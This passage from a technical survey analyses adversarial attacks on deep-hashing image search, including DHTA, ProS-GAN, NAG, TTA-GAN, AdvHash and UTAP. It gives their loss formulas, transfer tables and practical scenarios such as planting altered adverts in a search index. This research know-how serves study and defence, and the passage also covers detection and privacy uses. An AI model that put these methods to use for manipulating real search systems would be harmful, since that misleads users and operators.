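On NUS-WIDE, ProS-GAN is more than 1,000 times faster than DHTA, but it changes pixels by an average of nearly five brightness steps out of 255, compared with two for DHTA. Huang and Shen measured a similar gap on the same dataset, 1.75 for ProS-GAN against 0.64 for DHTA.

The 100-step version of DHTA is a closer match for ProS-GAN. On NUS-WIDE, ProS-GAN is still about 56 times faster, makes fainter changes, and scores 1 point higher. On MS-COCO, it scores 7 points higher.

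These times exclude training. Wang and colleagues trained the networks for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images, which is about 44,000 updates on NUS-WIDE with 10,500 images in batches of 24. The attacker needs white-box access throughout training, because J_code requires the victim model's gradient, and must train again for each new victim model. The attacker can also target only categories in PrototypeNet's label list, whereas DHTA needs just a few pictures of the target.

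The 2023 evaluation reported a training time of a few hours and divided it among the test queries. On NUS-WIDE, ProS-GAN averaged about 5 seconds per image and DHTA 0.58. ProS-GAN's total for 2,100 queries is nearly three hours, so an attacker would have to alter about 18,000 images before it became faster than the full DHTA. The 20-step version of DHTA takes 0.01 seconds per image, which raises the break-even point to around a million images. Most of ProS-GAN's time goes into training the generator, since THA, which also trains a network for its prototype code, averaged only 0.08 seconds per image with training included.

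### Transfer across code lengths and networks

Wang and colleagues also tested how well the altered images transfer between DPSH models built on three standard image networks (AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-18), each with 12-bit and 32-bit codes. The table shows the gain in t-MAP, in points, over clean queries on NUS-WIDE, with ProS-GAN first and DHTA second. Rows are surrogate models and columns are victim models.

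| | AlexNet, 12 | AlexNet, 32 | VGG-11, 12 | VGG-11, 32 | ResNet-18, 12 | ResNet-18, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 12 | 21.0 / 17.0 | 20.5 / 15.9 | 8.2 / 0.7 | 8.5 / 1.4 | 5.0 / 0.1 | 5.2 / −0.4 |
| AlexNet, 32 | 19.7 / 14.2 | 23.6 / 17.4 | 8.8 / 0.5 | 10.3 / 1.3 | 8.6 / −0.2 | 9.8 / −0.7 |
| VGG-11, 12 | 6.6 / 0.9 | 6.3 / 0.7 | 22.2 / 18.5 | 20.4 / 19.3 | 8.7 / 1.2 | 8.7 / 1.2 |
| VGG-11, 32 | 6.5 / 0.7 | 7.4 / 0.8 | 20.9 / 17.8 | 22.6 / 20.0 | 9.8 / 0.8 | 10.2 / 0.9 |
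| ResNet-18, 12 | 5.0 / 0.0 | 4.9 / 0.1 | 5.1 / −0.8 | 4.8 / −0.2 | 17.3 / 14.0 | 16.4 / 13.1 |
| ResNet-18, 32 | 5.2 / −0.1 | 4.4 / 0.0 | 3.9 / −1.2 | 4.1 / −0.3 | 13.4 / 11.8 | 21.9 / 16.8 |

Changing only the code length costs either attack little, probably because models with the same architecture learn many of the same features.

Changing the network weakens the attack much more. When attacks generated on 32-bit AlexNet are tested on 12-bit VGG-11, t-MAP rises 8.84 points over clean images for ProS-GAN and 0.47 for DHTA. Across all network changes, ProS-GAN raises t-MAP by 4 to 10 points, while DHTA's effect ranges from a 1.2-point drop to a 1.4-point rise.

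The paper concludes that DHTA fails to transfer between networks, but that holds only for NUS-WIDE. When attacks were transferred from VGG-11 to ResNet-18, DHTA gained 9 to 10 points on FLICKR-25K and 8 to 9 on MS-COCO. ProS-GAN gained more, with 16 to 19 points on FLICKR-25K and 12 to 16 on MS-COCO.

### Why ProS-GAN transfers better

Wang and colleagues credit their attack's performance to the prototype code and to the discriminator, whose category outputs are supposed to force information about the target into the image. Either part could help the altered images work on other models, but they ran the ablations only on the model that the generator had trained against, so the results can't show which part helps.

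A better target code probably doesn't fully explain why ProS-GAN's attacks transfer better than DHTA's. On 32-bit AlexNet, the model used to craft the attacks, ProS-GAN gained 23.6 points and DHTA gained 17.4. On 12-bit VGG-11, ProS-GAN kept 37% of its gain, while DHTA kept 3%. These shares should be closer if ProS-GAN were just a stronger version of the same attack. The discriminator's contribution is also uncertain. Its training rewards it for labelling altered dog images as trucks, so it may learn to recognise traces left by the generator that have no effect on another hashing model.

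The generator itself may matter more. DHTA adjusts each image separately and can exploit quirks in how one model responds to that image. A generator uses the same parameters for thousands of images, which favours changes that suit the category in general. Those changes are more likely to work on other models.

A simpler possible explanation is that the full DHTA changes pixels less than half as much as ProS-GAN on NUS-WIDE, and smaller changes may not work on another network. The 100-step DHTA would have been a good control because its changes are larger than ProS-GAN's, but it wasn't included in the transfer tests.

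ProS-GAN's advantage over DHTA also shrank in a later black-box comparison. Huang and Shen tested both attacks against DPSH on NUS-WIDE, and ProS-GAN led by about half a point or less at every code length. With 32-bit codes, ProS-GAN scored 48.9%, DHTA 48.4% and clean queries 46.4%. Transfer was a by-product of ProS-GAN's design, whereas the later TTA-GAN trains a generator specifically for it.

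## Targeted attacks designed for unseen models

Two attacks are designed mainly to transfer to unseen models. *You See What I Want You To See* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) introduced noise-induced adversarial generation (NAG), a gradient attack that injects random noise while computing the perturbation. *Targeted Transferable Attack against Deep Hashing Retrieval* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced TTA-GAN, which trains a generator instead.

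### Planting an image in the database

Xiao and Wang's attacker plants an altered image in the database and leaves users' queries unchanged. This is feasible because search services crawl the web for pictures, and some store the pictures that users search with. For example, an advertiser who wants a beer advert to appear when people search with a photo of facial lotion could alter the advert until its hash code is close to those of lotion photos, then publish it. The poisoning attack of Li and colleagues also works on unaltered queries, but it requires access to the training data, whereas Xiao and Wang's attack only requires the service to index the altered image.

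The search system in these experiments returns every stored image within five bits of the query. Xiao and Wang count an attack as successful if a search with the altered image returns at least 10 images from the target category. Since distance is the same in both directions, a search with any of those images would return the altered image if it were planted in the database. The threshold is fairly low, since an ImageNet category can have 1,300 training images, and 10 is less than 1% of them. The measure also doesn't account for where the planted image would appear in a long list of results.

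### Why most attacks fail to transfer and some pairs are easier

In a preliminary test, Xiao and Wang ran four standard attacks on a ResNet152 hashing model and tried the altered images on ResNet50. Fewer than 1% succeeded, compared with about 10% for image classifiers. A classifier always outputs a label, but a hash code can land where there is nothing to retrieve. With 64-bit codes, about 8.3 million codes lie within five bits of any given code. Even if 100 categories each had one such neighbourhood, together they would cover only one in 22 billion possible codes. An altered image that misses its target on the victim model therefore often returns no results.

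The failures vary by image pair, however. Xiao and Wang call a source and target image a vulnerable pair if, before the attack, the surrogate model gives them codes more than 5 and at most 18 bits apart. After the attack, the altered images from these pairs averaged about 16 bits from their targets on the victim model, compared with 25 for other pairs. Most of the successful transfers came from pairs that started 10 to 20 bits apart.

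This is probably because the similarities between images partly match across models trained on the same categories, even if the models' individual bits mean different things. The match may be closer for models trained with CSQ, since *Once and for All* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) found that their overall hash centres nearly coincide. An attacker can look for vulnerable pairs on the surrogate without access to the victim.

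### How the noise enters the attack

Even among vulnerable pairs, most attacks fail. Xiao and Wang suspected that the failed images had only just reached the target on the surrogate, so they tested how much random noise an altered image could take before its code was more than five bits from the target. They removed the component of the noise parallel to the perturbation so that the noise could not directly strengthen or undo the attack.

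The attacks differed widely in how well they tolerated noise. With a perturbation budget of 16/255 and noise of up to 32 brightness steps, PGD's success rate on the surrogate fell from 96.7% to 24.0%. The rate for diverse inputs (DI), an attack that randomly transforms the image before each gradient step, fell to 29.0%. A version with momentum, which carries over part of the previous gradients, still succeeded 96.5% of the time. Attacks that tolerated noise better generally transferred better, which suggests that noise tolerance aids transfer, but the comparison covers too few attacks to establish causation.

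NAG makes this tolerance part of the attack. With x_t as one target image and r as random Gaussian noise, it solves

minimise d(x′, x_t), subject to mean d(x′ + r, x_t) ≤ 5, with every pixel of x′ within ε of x

The mean is over many draws of the noise. To handle the condition, Xiao and Wang turn it into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

L = d(x′, x_t) + λ · (mean d(x′ + r, x_t) − 5)

At each step, the attack draws fresh noise, estimates the mean from a few noisy copies and moves the pixels in the direction that lowers L. It then raises λ if the copies are more than five bits from the target on average, and lowers it if they are closer. As in other gradient attacks, the attack uses the network's real-valued outputs in place of the bits. One, four or eight noisy copies per step all worked well.

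Suppose two perturbations both bring an image within 2 bits of the target, but under noise the first averages 4 bits away and the second 15. PGD's objective ranks them equally. With λ = 1, NAG's loss is 1 for the first and 12 for the second.

The noise should reduce overfitting to the surrogate. A pixel adjustment that exploits a quirk of the surrogate at one exact point tends to stop working when the pixels shift slightly, so its contribution averages out over the noisy copies, while adjustments that work across a whole neighbourhood remain. The resulting image should sit some distance from the boundaries of the target category on all sides, which makes it more likely to stay inside them when a different network has them in somewhat different places. This is still a conjecture, because changing the model moves the boundaries rather than the image, and not necessarily at random.

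The attacker also has to choose the noise strength. NAG runs the attack at several strengths and keeps the image that tolerates the most noise on the surrogate, so this choice doesn't require the victim model either.

### Black-box results on six networks

Xiao and Wang trained HashNet models on 100 ImageNet categories with six networks: ResNet34, ResNet101, ResNet152, ResNeXt101, SE-ResNet50 and DenseNet161. They paired 500 source images with one target image from each category, then sampled equal numbers of vulnerable and other pairs. The attacks ran for 32 steps with a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the 8/255 common in other hashing experiments. The table gives the average success rate over all 30 combinations of a surrogate model with a different victim model. The activation attack (AA) is designed to reproduce the target image's features inside the network.

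| Attack | Vulnerable pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 7.6% | under 0.1% |
| AA | 9.2% | 0.2% |
| PGD | 11.1% | 0.5% |
| DI | 11.3% | 0.5% |
| DI with momentum | 11.6% | 0.9% |
| NAG | 16.9% | 1.8% |

NAG had the highest rate for vulnerable pairs in 26 of the 30 combinations. It trailed by the most from DenseNet161 to ResNet152, where it scored 19.4% and PGD scored 30.0%. For other pairs, half of NAG's total came from one surrogate, ResNet152, whose attacks reached 14.4% on the closely related ResNet101. The other five surrogates averaged 1.1%.

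The choice of pair matters more than the choice of attack. PGD's success rate was about twenty times as high for vulnerable pairs as for other pairs, while switching from PGD to NAG raised the rate by half for vulnerable pairs and three and a half times for the rest. An attacker who insists on a particular category is therefore still likely to fail, but has a reasonable chance if willing to settle for a nearby one.

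Some of the successes for vulnerable pairs may have had little to do with the attack. Xiao and Wang discarded pairs that were already within five bits on the surrogate, but some of the pairs they kept could still have been that close on the victim. They do not report results for unaltered images, which would show how often this happened. One reason to suspect it is that FGSM's images succeeded for only 7.9% of vulnerable pairs on the surrogate, DenseNet161, but for 12.9% on ResNet34. Subtracting the success rate for unaltered images would lower every rate in the first column but would not change NAG's lead of nearly six points over PGD.

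Low success rates matter less to an attacker who plants images than to one who alters a single query, because the first can plant many. If each image had an independent 16.9% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 84% of the time. With a 1.8% chance, at least one would succeed 17% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because images aimed at the same category tend to fail together.

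### Free advertising

Xiao and Wang's *Supplementary Material* shows two ways to choose targets for an advert, both using hash codes from the surrogate model. The first finds the category whose codes are closest to the advert's and aims altered copies of the advert at several images from that category. The second finds the several closest categories and aims one altered copy at each.

The closest categories often had a clear visual link to the advert. A beer advert matched lotion because most lotion photos contain bottles, a drinks advert with a dog in it matched Welsh springer spaniels, and a handbag advert with a person lying on their side matched studio couches. Further down the list, the matches looked arbitrary, such as leopards and clogs for an Android phone, and attacks on those categories succeeded less often. Spreading copies over many categories would reach more kinds of query but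 succeed less often. Who sees an advert therefore depends largely on what it resembles, and they may not be the people the advertiser wants to reach.

An operator could screen images before indexing them. *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval*, by Xiao, Wang and Xing Gao, detects targeted attacks by checking whether the network's outputs are unusually close to +1 and −1. Combined with two other checks, this method missed 0.34% of targeted attacks on ImageNet and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images. However, those attacks were computed on the same model that screened them. A planted image made on a surrogate model may not produce such extreme outputs on the victim model, so the check could be less effective against it.

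### Querying the victim instead

An attacker who can search the victim's database might adjust an image by trial and error instead of using a surrogate model. To test this, Xiao and Wang adapted Square Attack, a random-search method for attacking classifiers that needs only the model's output. A hashing system returns images instead of probabilities, so they used each category's share of the results in place of its probability.

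On 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, the untargeted version succeeded 98% to almost 100% of the time, while the targeted version never exceeded 0.7%. A larger perturbation budget didn't help. Almost any change to the hash code removes the original results, but on the way to a chosen category the code passes through empty regions where the search returns nothing, so the attacker can't tell which direction to go. The five-bit cutoff is partly responsible, since a system that always returned its nearest images would still give some guidance.

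Queries can also help to build a better surrogate. In *Efficient Multi-branch Black-box Semantic-aware Targeted Attack Against Deep Hashing Retrieval*, Huang and Shen (2025) submit images to the victim, train a copy to reproduce the order of the results, and then train a generator against the copy. Their attack, EmbSTar, raised t-MAP from 46.4% to 60.4% against 32-bit DPSH on NUS-WIDE, whereas the best of the five earlier attacks in the comparison reached 51.3%. Using queries to learn which images the victim treats as similar seems more useful than using them to test whether each small change to one image was an improvement.

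### TTA-GAN's target code and generator

NAG aims at one target image, although DHTA's results had already shown that a vote works better. TTA-GAN first uses Iterative Anchor code Optimization (IAO) to seek a code that better represents the target label. Zhu and colleagues report that IAO improves both white-box and black-box attacks.

DHTA's single vote already minimizes the total distance to the sample codes, so any advantage of IAO must come from a different goal or different information about the category.

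TTA-GAN then trains a generator, conditioned on the target, together with a discriminator. It makes two additions to improve transfer. The first applies several transformations to the generated image to reduce overfitting to the surrogate. NAG's noise has a similar purpose, since both methods require the attack to keep working when the image's pixels change.

The other addition is an ensemble version that attacks several surrogates at once. With classifiers, an attacker can average the outputs, but the bits of different hashing models need not correspond, so each surrogate needs its own target code. Zhu and colleagues designed their ensemble specifically for hashing, to preserve the target's meaning across models. They report better targeted black-box performance than earlier methods.

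### Separating the code, the noise and the generator

The comparison between NAG and PGD comes close to isolating the effect of the noise. Both attacks used the same pairs, budget and number of steps, and neither used an anchor code or a generator. But NAG also tried several noise strengths and kept the most tolerant image, so part of its lead could come from having several attempts. Running PGD from several random starts and selecting the result in the same way would show whether it does.

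The supplement's tests show that the noise also helps attacks transfer between classifiers. NAG transferred 4.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% for DI with momentum and 0.9% for PGD. In hashing, by contrast, momentum and random transformations gave almost no advantage over PGD for vulnerable pairs, but the noise still helped. The noise did not help on classifiers when the surrogate was DenseNet161, where NAG did no better than PGD.

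TTA-GAN changes the code, the way of altering the image and the training transformations together, so its overall lead can't be credited to any one of them. Some evidence on the code and the generator comes from other attacks. DHTA uses a vote and gradient steps, THA a learned code and gradient steps, and ProS-GAN a learned code and a generator. Huang and Shen ran all three in their black-box tests of HUANG, with these t-MAP scores for 32-bit codes on NUS-WIDE:

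| Victim model | Clean | DHTA | THA | ProS-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPSH | 46.4% | 48.4% | 49.1% | 48.9% |
| HashNet | 33.9% | 36.3% | 38.4% | 37.1% |
| CSQ | 41.5% | 44.2% | 47.8% | 45.2% |

The learned code added 0.7 to 3.5 points to a gradient attack, while replacing the gradient steps with a generator lost 0.3 to 2.6 points. This suggests that the target code contributes more to transfer than the generator does, contrary to what the original ProS-GAN experiments suggested. However, ProS-GAN may have been poorly trained in these tests, where it scored 26.9% against 16-bit DPSH on FLICKR-25K, less than half the clean score of 55.5%.

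Neither that comparison nor Liu and colleagues' main comparison for DiffHash includes NAG or TTA-GAN. The two most useful experiments for separating the causes would be to train TTA-GAN's generator towards DHTA's anchor code and to run NAG with the IAO code in place of a single target image.

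## AdvHash and other attacks that reuse one perturbation

DHTA, ProS-GAN and NAG all produce a different change for every image. With a universal perturbation, the attacker does the work once and then adds the same pattern δ to any number of images, including new ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2017 that such patterns exist for image classifiers. To find one for a search system, the attacker collects n training images and solves

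minimise (1/n) · [ L(x₁ + δ) + … + L(xₙ + δ) ], with every value of δ between −ε and ε

where L is the loss that an attack on a single image would use.

### Why one change for many images is harder

A single perturbation δ has to change the hash codes of many images, and the network's outputs for those images start at different values. For example, the first output might be −0.5 for a dog, −2 for a cat and +1 for a truck. The problem is easiest to see in a linear model, where adding δ shifts a given output by the same amount for every image.

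To set the bit to +1, a targeted attacker has to raise the output by just over 0.5 if the dog is the only image, but by just over 2 if the same pattern has to work on all three. The perturbation budget is limited, so a larger shift in one output may leave less of it for shifting the others.

The untargeted attack HAG instead tries to flip every bit of an image's code. Here an upward shift flips the bit for the dog and the cat, and a downward shift flips it for the truck, but no single shift flips it for all three.

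A shared shift can still push all the images towards one code. This is enough for an untargeted attack, because the search then returns nearly the same results for every query, and most of them are irrelevant to most queries. A targeted attack already aims for a shared code. Real networks are not linear, so the effect of δ varies from image to image. This gives the attacker more options, but a δ that works on the training images may fail on others.

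### Breaking rankings without class labels

*Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first universal attack on image search. The attack is untargeted. The victim models represented each image by a feature, a list of real numbers, instead of a hash code, and ranked stored images by the straight-line distance between features.

Retrieval datasets often indicate which images are similar but have no class labels, so Li and colleagues made their own groups. They computed the victim model's features for 6,403 photographs and clustered those features with k-means, a standard method for grouping nearby points. They compared three ways to use these clusters.

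One treats the cluster numbers as labels, trains a classifier to predict them and fools that classifier, much as earlier universal attacks did. Another attacks the relations between neighbours. For each training image x, it takes a near image from the same cluster and a far image from the most distant cluster, and minimises

[ α + d(far, x + δ) − d(near, x + δ) ]₊

Here d is the distance between features, α is a margin, and [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss is zero when the altered image is closer to the far image than to the near one by at least α. Engineers train search networks with the same formula, but with the near and far images swapped.

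The last version attacks the whole ranking. It samples images from each cluster and treats the reverse of the original cluster order as the ideal. The score is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), in which the image at position i contributes

(2^y − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

The rating y is higher for images that belong nearer the top of the ideal list. NDCG is the sum of these contributions divided by the sum for the ideal order. For example, suppose the near, middle and far images have ratings of 0, 1 and 2. In the original order they contribute 0, 0.63 and 1.5, or 2.13 in total. In the reverse order, which is the ideal one here, the total is 3.63. The attack starts at an NDCG of 0.59 and reaches 1 if it reverses the list.

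NDCG changes only when two images swap places. Average precision poses the same obstacle for the later PTA, which smooths the comparisons. Li and colleagues instead sum gradients over pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs whose swap would change NDCG more. In the example, swapping the near and far images would raise the score by 0.41, compared with 0.10 for the near and middle images and 0.07 for the middle and far images.

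### Results on photographs of landmarks

Li and colleagues trained their patterns on 1,691 photographs and tested them on two collections of landmark photographs, Oxford5k and Paris6k, and on revised versions of both. The six victim models paired each of three networks with each of two ways of condensing the network's output into a feature, MAC and GeM. The table shows the average share of the retrieval score that each attack removed, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as 50%.

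| Victim model | Cluster labels | Neighbours | Whole ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, MAC | 15.5% | 44.4% | 48.3% |
| AlexNet, GeM | 43.5% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| VGG-16, MAC | 61.8% | 66.9% | 68.0% |
| VGG-16, GeM | 57.6% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| ResNet101, MAC | 31.3% | 59.7% | 62.6% |
| ResNet101, GeM | 23.8% | 66.7% | 68.5% |

On Oxford5k, for example, the ranking attack lowered the MAP of ResNet101 with GeM from 86.2% to 31.7%.

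Li and colleagues found that moving from cluster labels to neighbours added 5 to 43 points, while moving from neighbours to the whole ranking added only 1 to 4. The full list therefore contributed little in their experiments, though they argue that an attack on neighbours can't fundamentally solve the problem because it ignores that list. The example above suggests why the gain was small, since the swap between the nearest and farthest images also gets most of the weight in the ranking attack.

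The altered queries also retrieved recognisable kinds of image. In the published examples, photographs of buildings retrieved dogs under the label attack, and mostly sculptures or oil paintings under the other two. The linear model predicts roughly this, with the pattern moving many images towards the same region of feature space, although an untargeted attacker doesn't choose which images are there.

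Search systems accept images of many sizes, and resizing can spoil a fine pattern. Li and colleagues therefore resized each training image at random and resized δ to match. When they trained at sizes between 256 and 1,024 pixels, the pattern cut the score by 56.9% for AlexNet with GeM and 63.7% for VGG-16 with GeM. Training at a fixed 362 pixels, the size used to train the victim models, cut it by only 16.9% and 25.9%. Existing attacks on hashing still fail once a social network has post-processed the picture, according to *Three-in-One* (2024), which proposes a more robust universal perturbation for hash-based face search.

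The patterns transferred well between models that shared a network and differed only in pooling, removing 35% to 68% of the score. Between different networks, they removed 8% to 24%. An attacker who knows the victim's architecture but not its parameters can do better by training a copy on the victim's ranked lists. Patterns from such copies removed 39.7% of the score for AlexNet with GeM and 44.7% for VGG-16 with GeM, compared with 33.0% and 28.9% for patterns from the ImageNet networks that had been fine-tuned to make the victims.

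Li and colleagues also tried a pattern on Google Images with 100 landmark photographs and found that 62.85% of the images returned for the clean queries were missing from the results for the altered ones. They give no figure for random noise of the same size, so it is hard to tell how many of those images would have disappeared after any small change.

### AdvHash, one patch for one class

*AdvHash* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies a reusable, targeted perturbation to deep hashing. The perturbation is a patch, a visible pattern that covers a small part of the image. It can change the pixels it covers drastically but leaves the rest unchanged. Each patch makes images of one chosen class retrieve images of one target class, so an attacker who wants both dog and cat images to retrieve trucks needs two patches.

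The attack is easier when all the source images come from one class, because their codes start out similar. With 64-bit codes, most dog images need roughly the same 32 bits flipped to match the codes of truck images. A perturbation for the whole database has to push all 64 bits toward the target values, because at every position some images have the wrong bit.

### From two sets to one point

Hu and colleagues start from what they call a set-to-set problem. The attacker has a set of source images and wants to move all their codes into the area where the target category's codes cluster. If c₁ to cₙ are the codes of the patched source images and h₁ to hₘ are the target codes, one natural way to write this is

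minimise the sum of d(cᵢ, hⱼ) over every source image i and every target code j

They then replace the target set with a single anchor code hₐ, found by DHTA's majority vote. The problem becomes set-to-point:

minimise d(c₁, hₐ) + … + d(cₙ, hₐ)

Both versions have the same ideal solution, a patch that makes every source image hash to the anchor code, because that code minimises the total distance to the target codes.

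The set-to-set and set-to-point versions differ when the patch can't make an image's code match the anchor code exactly. Suppose there are nine target codes, all with +1 at the first position and five with +1 at the second. In the set-to-set sum, a wrong first bit adds nine disagreements and a wrong second bit adds a net one. In the set-to-point sum, both errors count equally. The anchor code records the majority value of each bit but not the size of the majority, so the attacker may use part of the patch to correct a bit that hardly matters. This should weaken the attack only slightly for models with compact classes, where most bits are nearly unanimous.

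### Combining gradients from different images

DHTA follows the gradient from one image. In AdvHash, every source image supplies its own gradient for the same patch, and these gradients can conflict. For example, three dog images might have 64-bit codes that are 4, 6 and 30 bits from the anchor code. At one pixel of the patch, the gradients from the two closer images each push towards a brighter value with a strength of 2, while the gradient from the third pushes towards a darker value with a strength of 3. A plain sum makes the pixel brighter by 1, which helps the two images that are already close to the anchor code and moves the third further away.

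Hu and colleagues weight the gradients before adding them:

G = w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ

The weights depend on how far each image's code is from the anchor code, and the attack updates them as the patch develops. Hu and colleagues call the method product-based because the inner product of the two codes gives the distance. For the three dogs, the inner products are 56, 52 and 4.

Weights can change the direction of a step. If each weight equals the distance, a rule used here only for illustration, the total is 2 × 4 + 2 × 6 − 3 × 30 = −70, so the pixel becomes darker and the attack works on the dog furthest from the target. Under such a rule, however, an unusual photograph that will never reach the target could dominate the patch. The official code, CGCL-codes' *AdvHash*, includes a threshold on the product, which presumably separates images that are close enough to the anchor code from those that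 are not yet. It also replaces the sign function with the curve tanh(αx), as DHTA does.

### How well the patch works

Hu and colleagues report that AdvHash was highly effective against two leading hashing methods on benchmark datasets. The official code attacks CSQ and HashNet models built on ResNet50 or VGG16. It keeps separate lists of training and test images for the source class, so an experimenter can check whether a patch works on images not used to train it.

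Tang and colleagues tested an untargeted version of AdvHash on photographs of 28 people from each of two face collections, CASIA-WebFace and VGGFace2. For each person, they aimed a patch at the opposite of that person's hash centre, then added the patches together. For comparison, they gave DHTA the same kind of target and added up its perturbations for individual images. The table gives MAP for 64-bit CSQ models, with the attacks computed on the victim model itself.

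| Network | CASIA, clean | CASIA, DHTA sum | CASIA, AdvHash | VGGFace2, clean | VGGFace2, DHTA sum | VGGFace2, AdvHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 91.1% | 42.0% | 8.6% | 96.0% | 51.3% | 39.5% |
| ResNet50 | 91.1% | 57.3% | 5.7% | 95.2% | 63.7% | 21.6% |
| VGG16 | 89.5% | 63.9% | 3.5% | 95.4% | 52.3% | 4.0% |
| VGG19 | 86.3% | 48.6% | 6.4% | 93.3% | 59.5% | 3.9% |

With 28 people, a random ranking would score about 4%, so the patch made the search little better than random in six of the eight cases. The exceptions were the two ResNet models on VGGFace2.

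The DHTA columns show that simply adding up changes made for single images doesn't produce a good universal perturbation. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the changes' different objectives, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the AdvHash patches also had different objectives, one for each person. Another likely reason is that each DHTA change fitted only one photograph, whereas each AdvHash patch already worked across many photographs of its person before the patches were added together. A patch also usually allows much larger changes to the pixels it covers.

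These scores show that the right person disappears from the results, but not whether the attacker's chosen person appears instead, which is what AdvHash was designed to achieve. Tang and colleagues also found that the patch transferred poorly to other models.

### One image, one class or the whole database

Researchers use "universal" loosely. Tang and colleagues call AdvHash class-wise and distinguish it from attacks that cover every image. An attack's scope determines how much the attacker must know about an image and how many perturbations they need to send images from any of 100 categories to any other.

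| Scope of a targeted attack | Example | What the attacker needs to know about the query | Perturbations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | DHTA | The image itself | One per query and target |
| One class | AdvHash | Its class | 9,900 |
| Whole database | One pattern per target | Nothing | 100 |

An untargeted attack on the whole database, such as that of Li and colleagues, needs only one pattern. The class-wise figure is high because each of the 100 source classes needs a patch for each of the 99 others. An attacker with one advert to promote needs at most 99 patches, but still has to know what each query shows before choosing one. This is easy for someone who alters their own photographs, but harder for malicious software that adds a pattern to whatever a user uploads.

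### Two targeted universal attacks from 2024

Two papers from 2024 combine a universal perturbation with a chosen target. With g as the target code, the basic problem is

minimise −(1/nK) · [ g·tanh(β f(x₁ + δ)) + … + g·tanh(β f(xₙ + δ)) ], with every value of δ between −ε and ε

This is DHTA's objective averaged over many images, with one δ for all of them.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, who also developed TTA-GAN, add a feature consistency loss to their attack in *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Attack for Deep Hashing* (2024). Huang and Shen credit this loss with making universal perturbations more stable and more aggressive. It may help because features contain more detail than the final bits. If two altered images have the same code but very different features, the code loss is almost the same for both, but a feature loss can still pull them together. However, the DHTA experiments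 showed that features alone make a poor target.

Meng, Chen and Cao (2024) also address targeted universal attacks in *Targeted Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Hash Networks*. Huang and Shen's later comparison of targeted attacks omits AdvHash and both 2024 methods, so it does not show how much weaker an attack becomes when it reuses one perturbation. Measuring that loss would require running DHTA and a universal attack with the same target codes and budget, on images that the universal attack had not used in training.

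## UTAP, one perturbation against face retrieval on many models

Universal perturbations can also protect privacy. Tang and colleagues describe a stranger who submits someone's LinkedIn portrait to a face search and gets back everyday photos that reveal the person's job, health and interests. If the person had altered the portrait before publishing it, the search could have returned photos of other people instead. Universal transferable adversarial perturbation (UTAP) is a single pattern that everyone in the database can add to their photos for this purpose. It is untargeted because it doesn't matter which other people's photos come back.

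Tang and colleagues assume that the user knows who is in the database and has a few photos of each person. The user knows nothing about the victim model, including its network, parameters and training method, so the method builds the perturbation on a surrogate model. The assumption about the database is strong, because an ordinary person can't list everyone in a scraped collection, although a company that runs a photo-sharing site might come close.

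### The overall hash centre

Tang and colleagues plotted the codes that several CSQ models built on different networks produced for the same face photos. The clusters looked similar across models, and the overall hash centre, a code that represents the whole dataset, was almost the same. They inferred that a perturbation that moves photos away from this centre on one model should also do so on others.

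The centre comes from two rounds of DHTA's majority vote. The first round combines the codes of each person's photos into a centre for that person. The example below uses 6-bit codes.

| Person | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Person's centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | + + − + − − | + + − + + − | + − − + − − | + + − + − − |
| Ben | + − + + − − | + − + + − + | − − + + − − | + − + + − − |
| Cal | − + + − + − | − + − − + − | − − + − + − | − + + − + − |

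In the second round, the three centres vote, and the overall centre is + + + + − −. With c as this centre, UTAP solves

minimise (1/nK) · [ c·tanh(f(x₁ + δ)) + … + c·tanh(f(xₙ + δ)) ], with every value of δ between −ε and ε

This is HAG's objective with one shared code, c, in place of each image's own. It is lowest when every photo has the opposite code, −c. UTAP leaves out the factor β that other attacks use to keep the gradient from vanishing. Tang and colleagues argue that β isn't needed, because c is not close to any one image's code and no perturbation is likely to make all the codes exactly opposite to c.

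In the example, −c is − − − − + +. Cal's three photos are 3, 2 and 2 bits from it, while Ann's are 5, 4 and 4 bits away, as are Ben's. If the perturbation worked perfectly, every search would return Cal's photos first, which would protect Ann and Ben but not Cal.

An average score can hide this problem. If every search returned photos of the same person, MAP would be 1/28, or 3.57%, for 28 people with equal numbers of queries. *Three-in-One*, a follow-up from the same group, reports exactly 3.57% for an AdvHash patch on one model. If the searches behind that score did all return the same person, that person had no protection.

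### Subtasks and summed gradients

A single centre can be hard to optimise for, because photos whose codes are very close to it or already far from it may contribute little to the gradient. UTAP therefore adds subtasks, an idea from meta-learning, in which practice on small related tasks guides the main one. Each update of the perturbation has four steps:

1. Draw ten random groups of 2 to 27 people and hold the vote within each group to get ten sub-centres.
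2. For each sub-centre, compute the gradient that moves the photos away from it and take a trial step of the full size ε.
3. After each trial step, compute the gradient that moves the photos away from the overall centre.
4. Add up all the gradients, change each value of δ by 0.02 in the direction of the total, and cut back any value that exceeds ε.

Steps 2 and 3 run ten times per update, and there are 100 updates, for a total of 20,000 gradient calculations. Repeating them helps only if each run uses different photos, because δ and the sub-centres don't change until the update.

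UTAP adds up the gradients from different photos, whereas the usual way to adapt a single-image attack is to add up the finished perturbations. Suppose one photo's gradient pushes a pixel towards brighter with a strength of 5, and two others push it towards darker with a strength of 1 each. The gradients add up to 3 towards brighter. Finished perturbations often reach the size limit however weak the gradient is, so here they might be +16, −16 and −16 brightness steps. Their sum makes the pixel darker, even though the strongest gradient pushes it towards brighter.

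### Results across networks and code lengths

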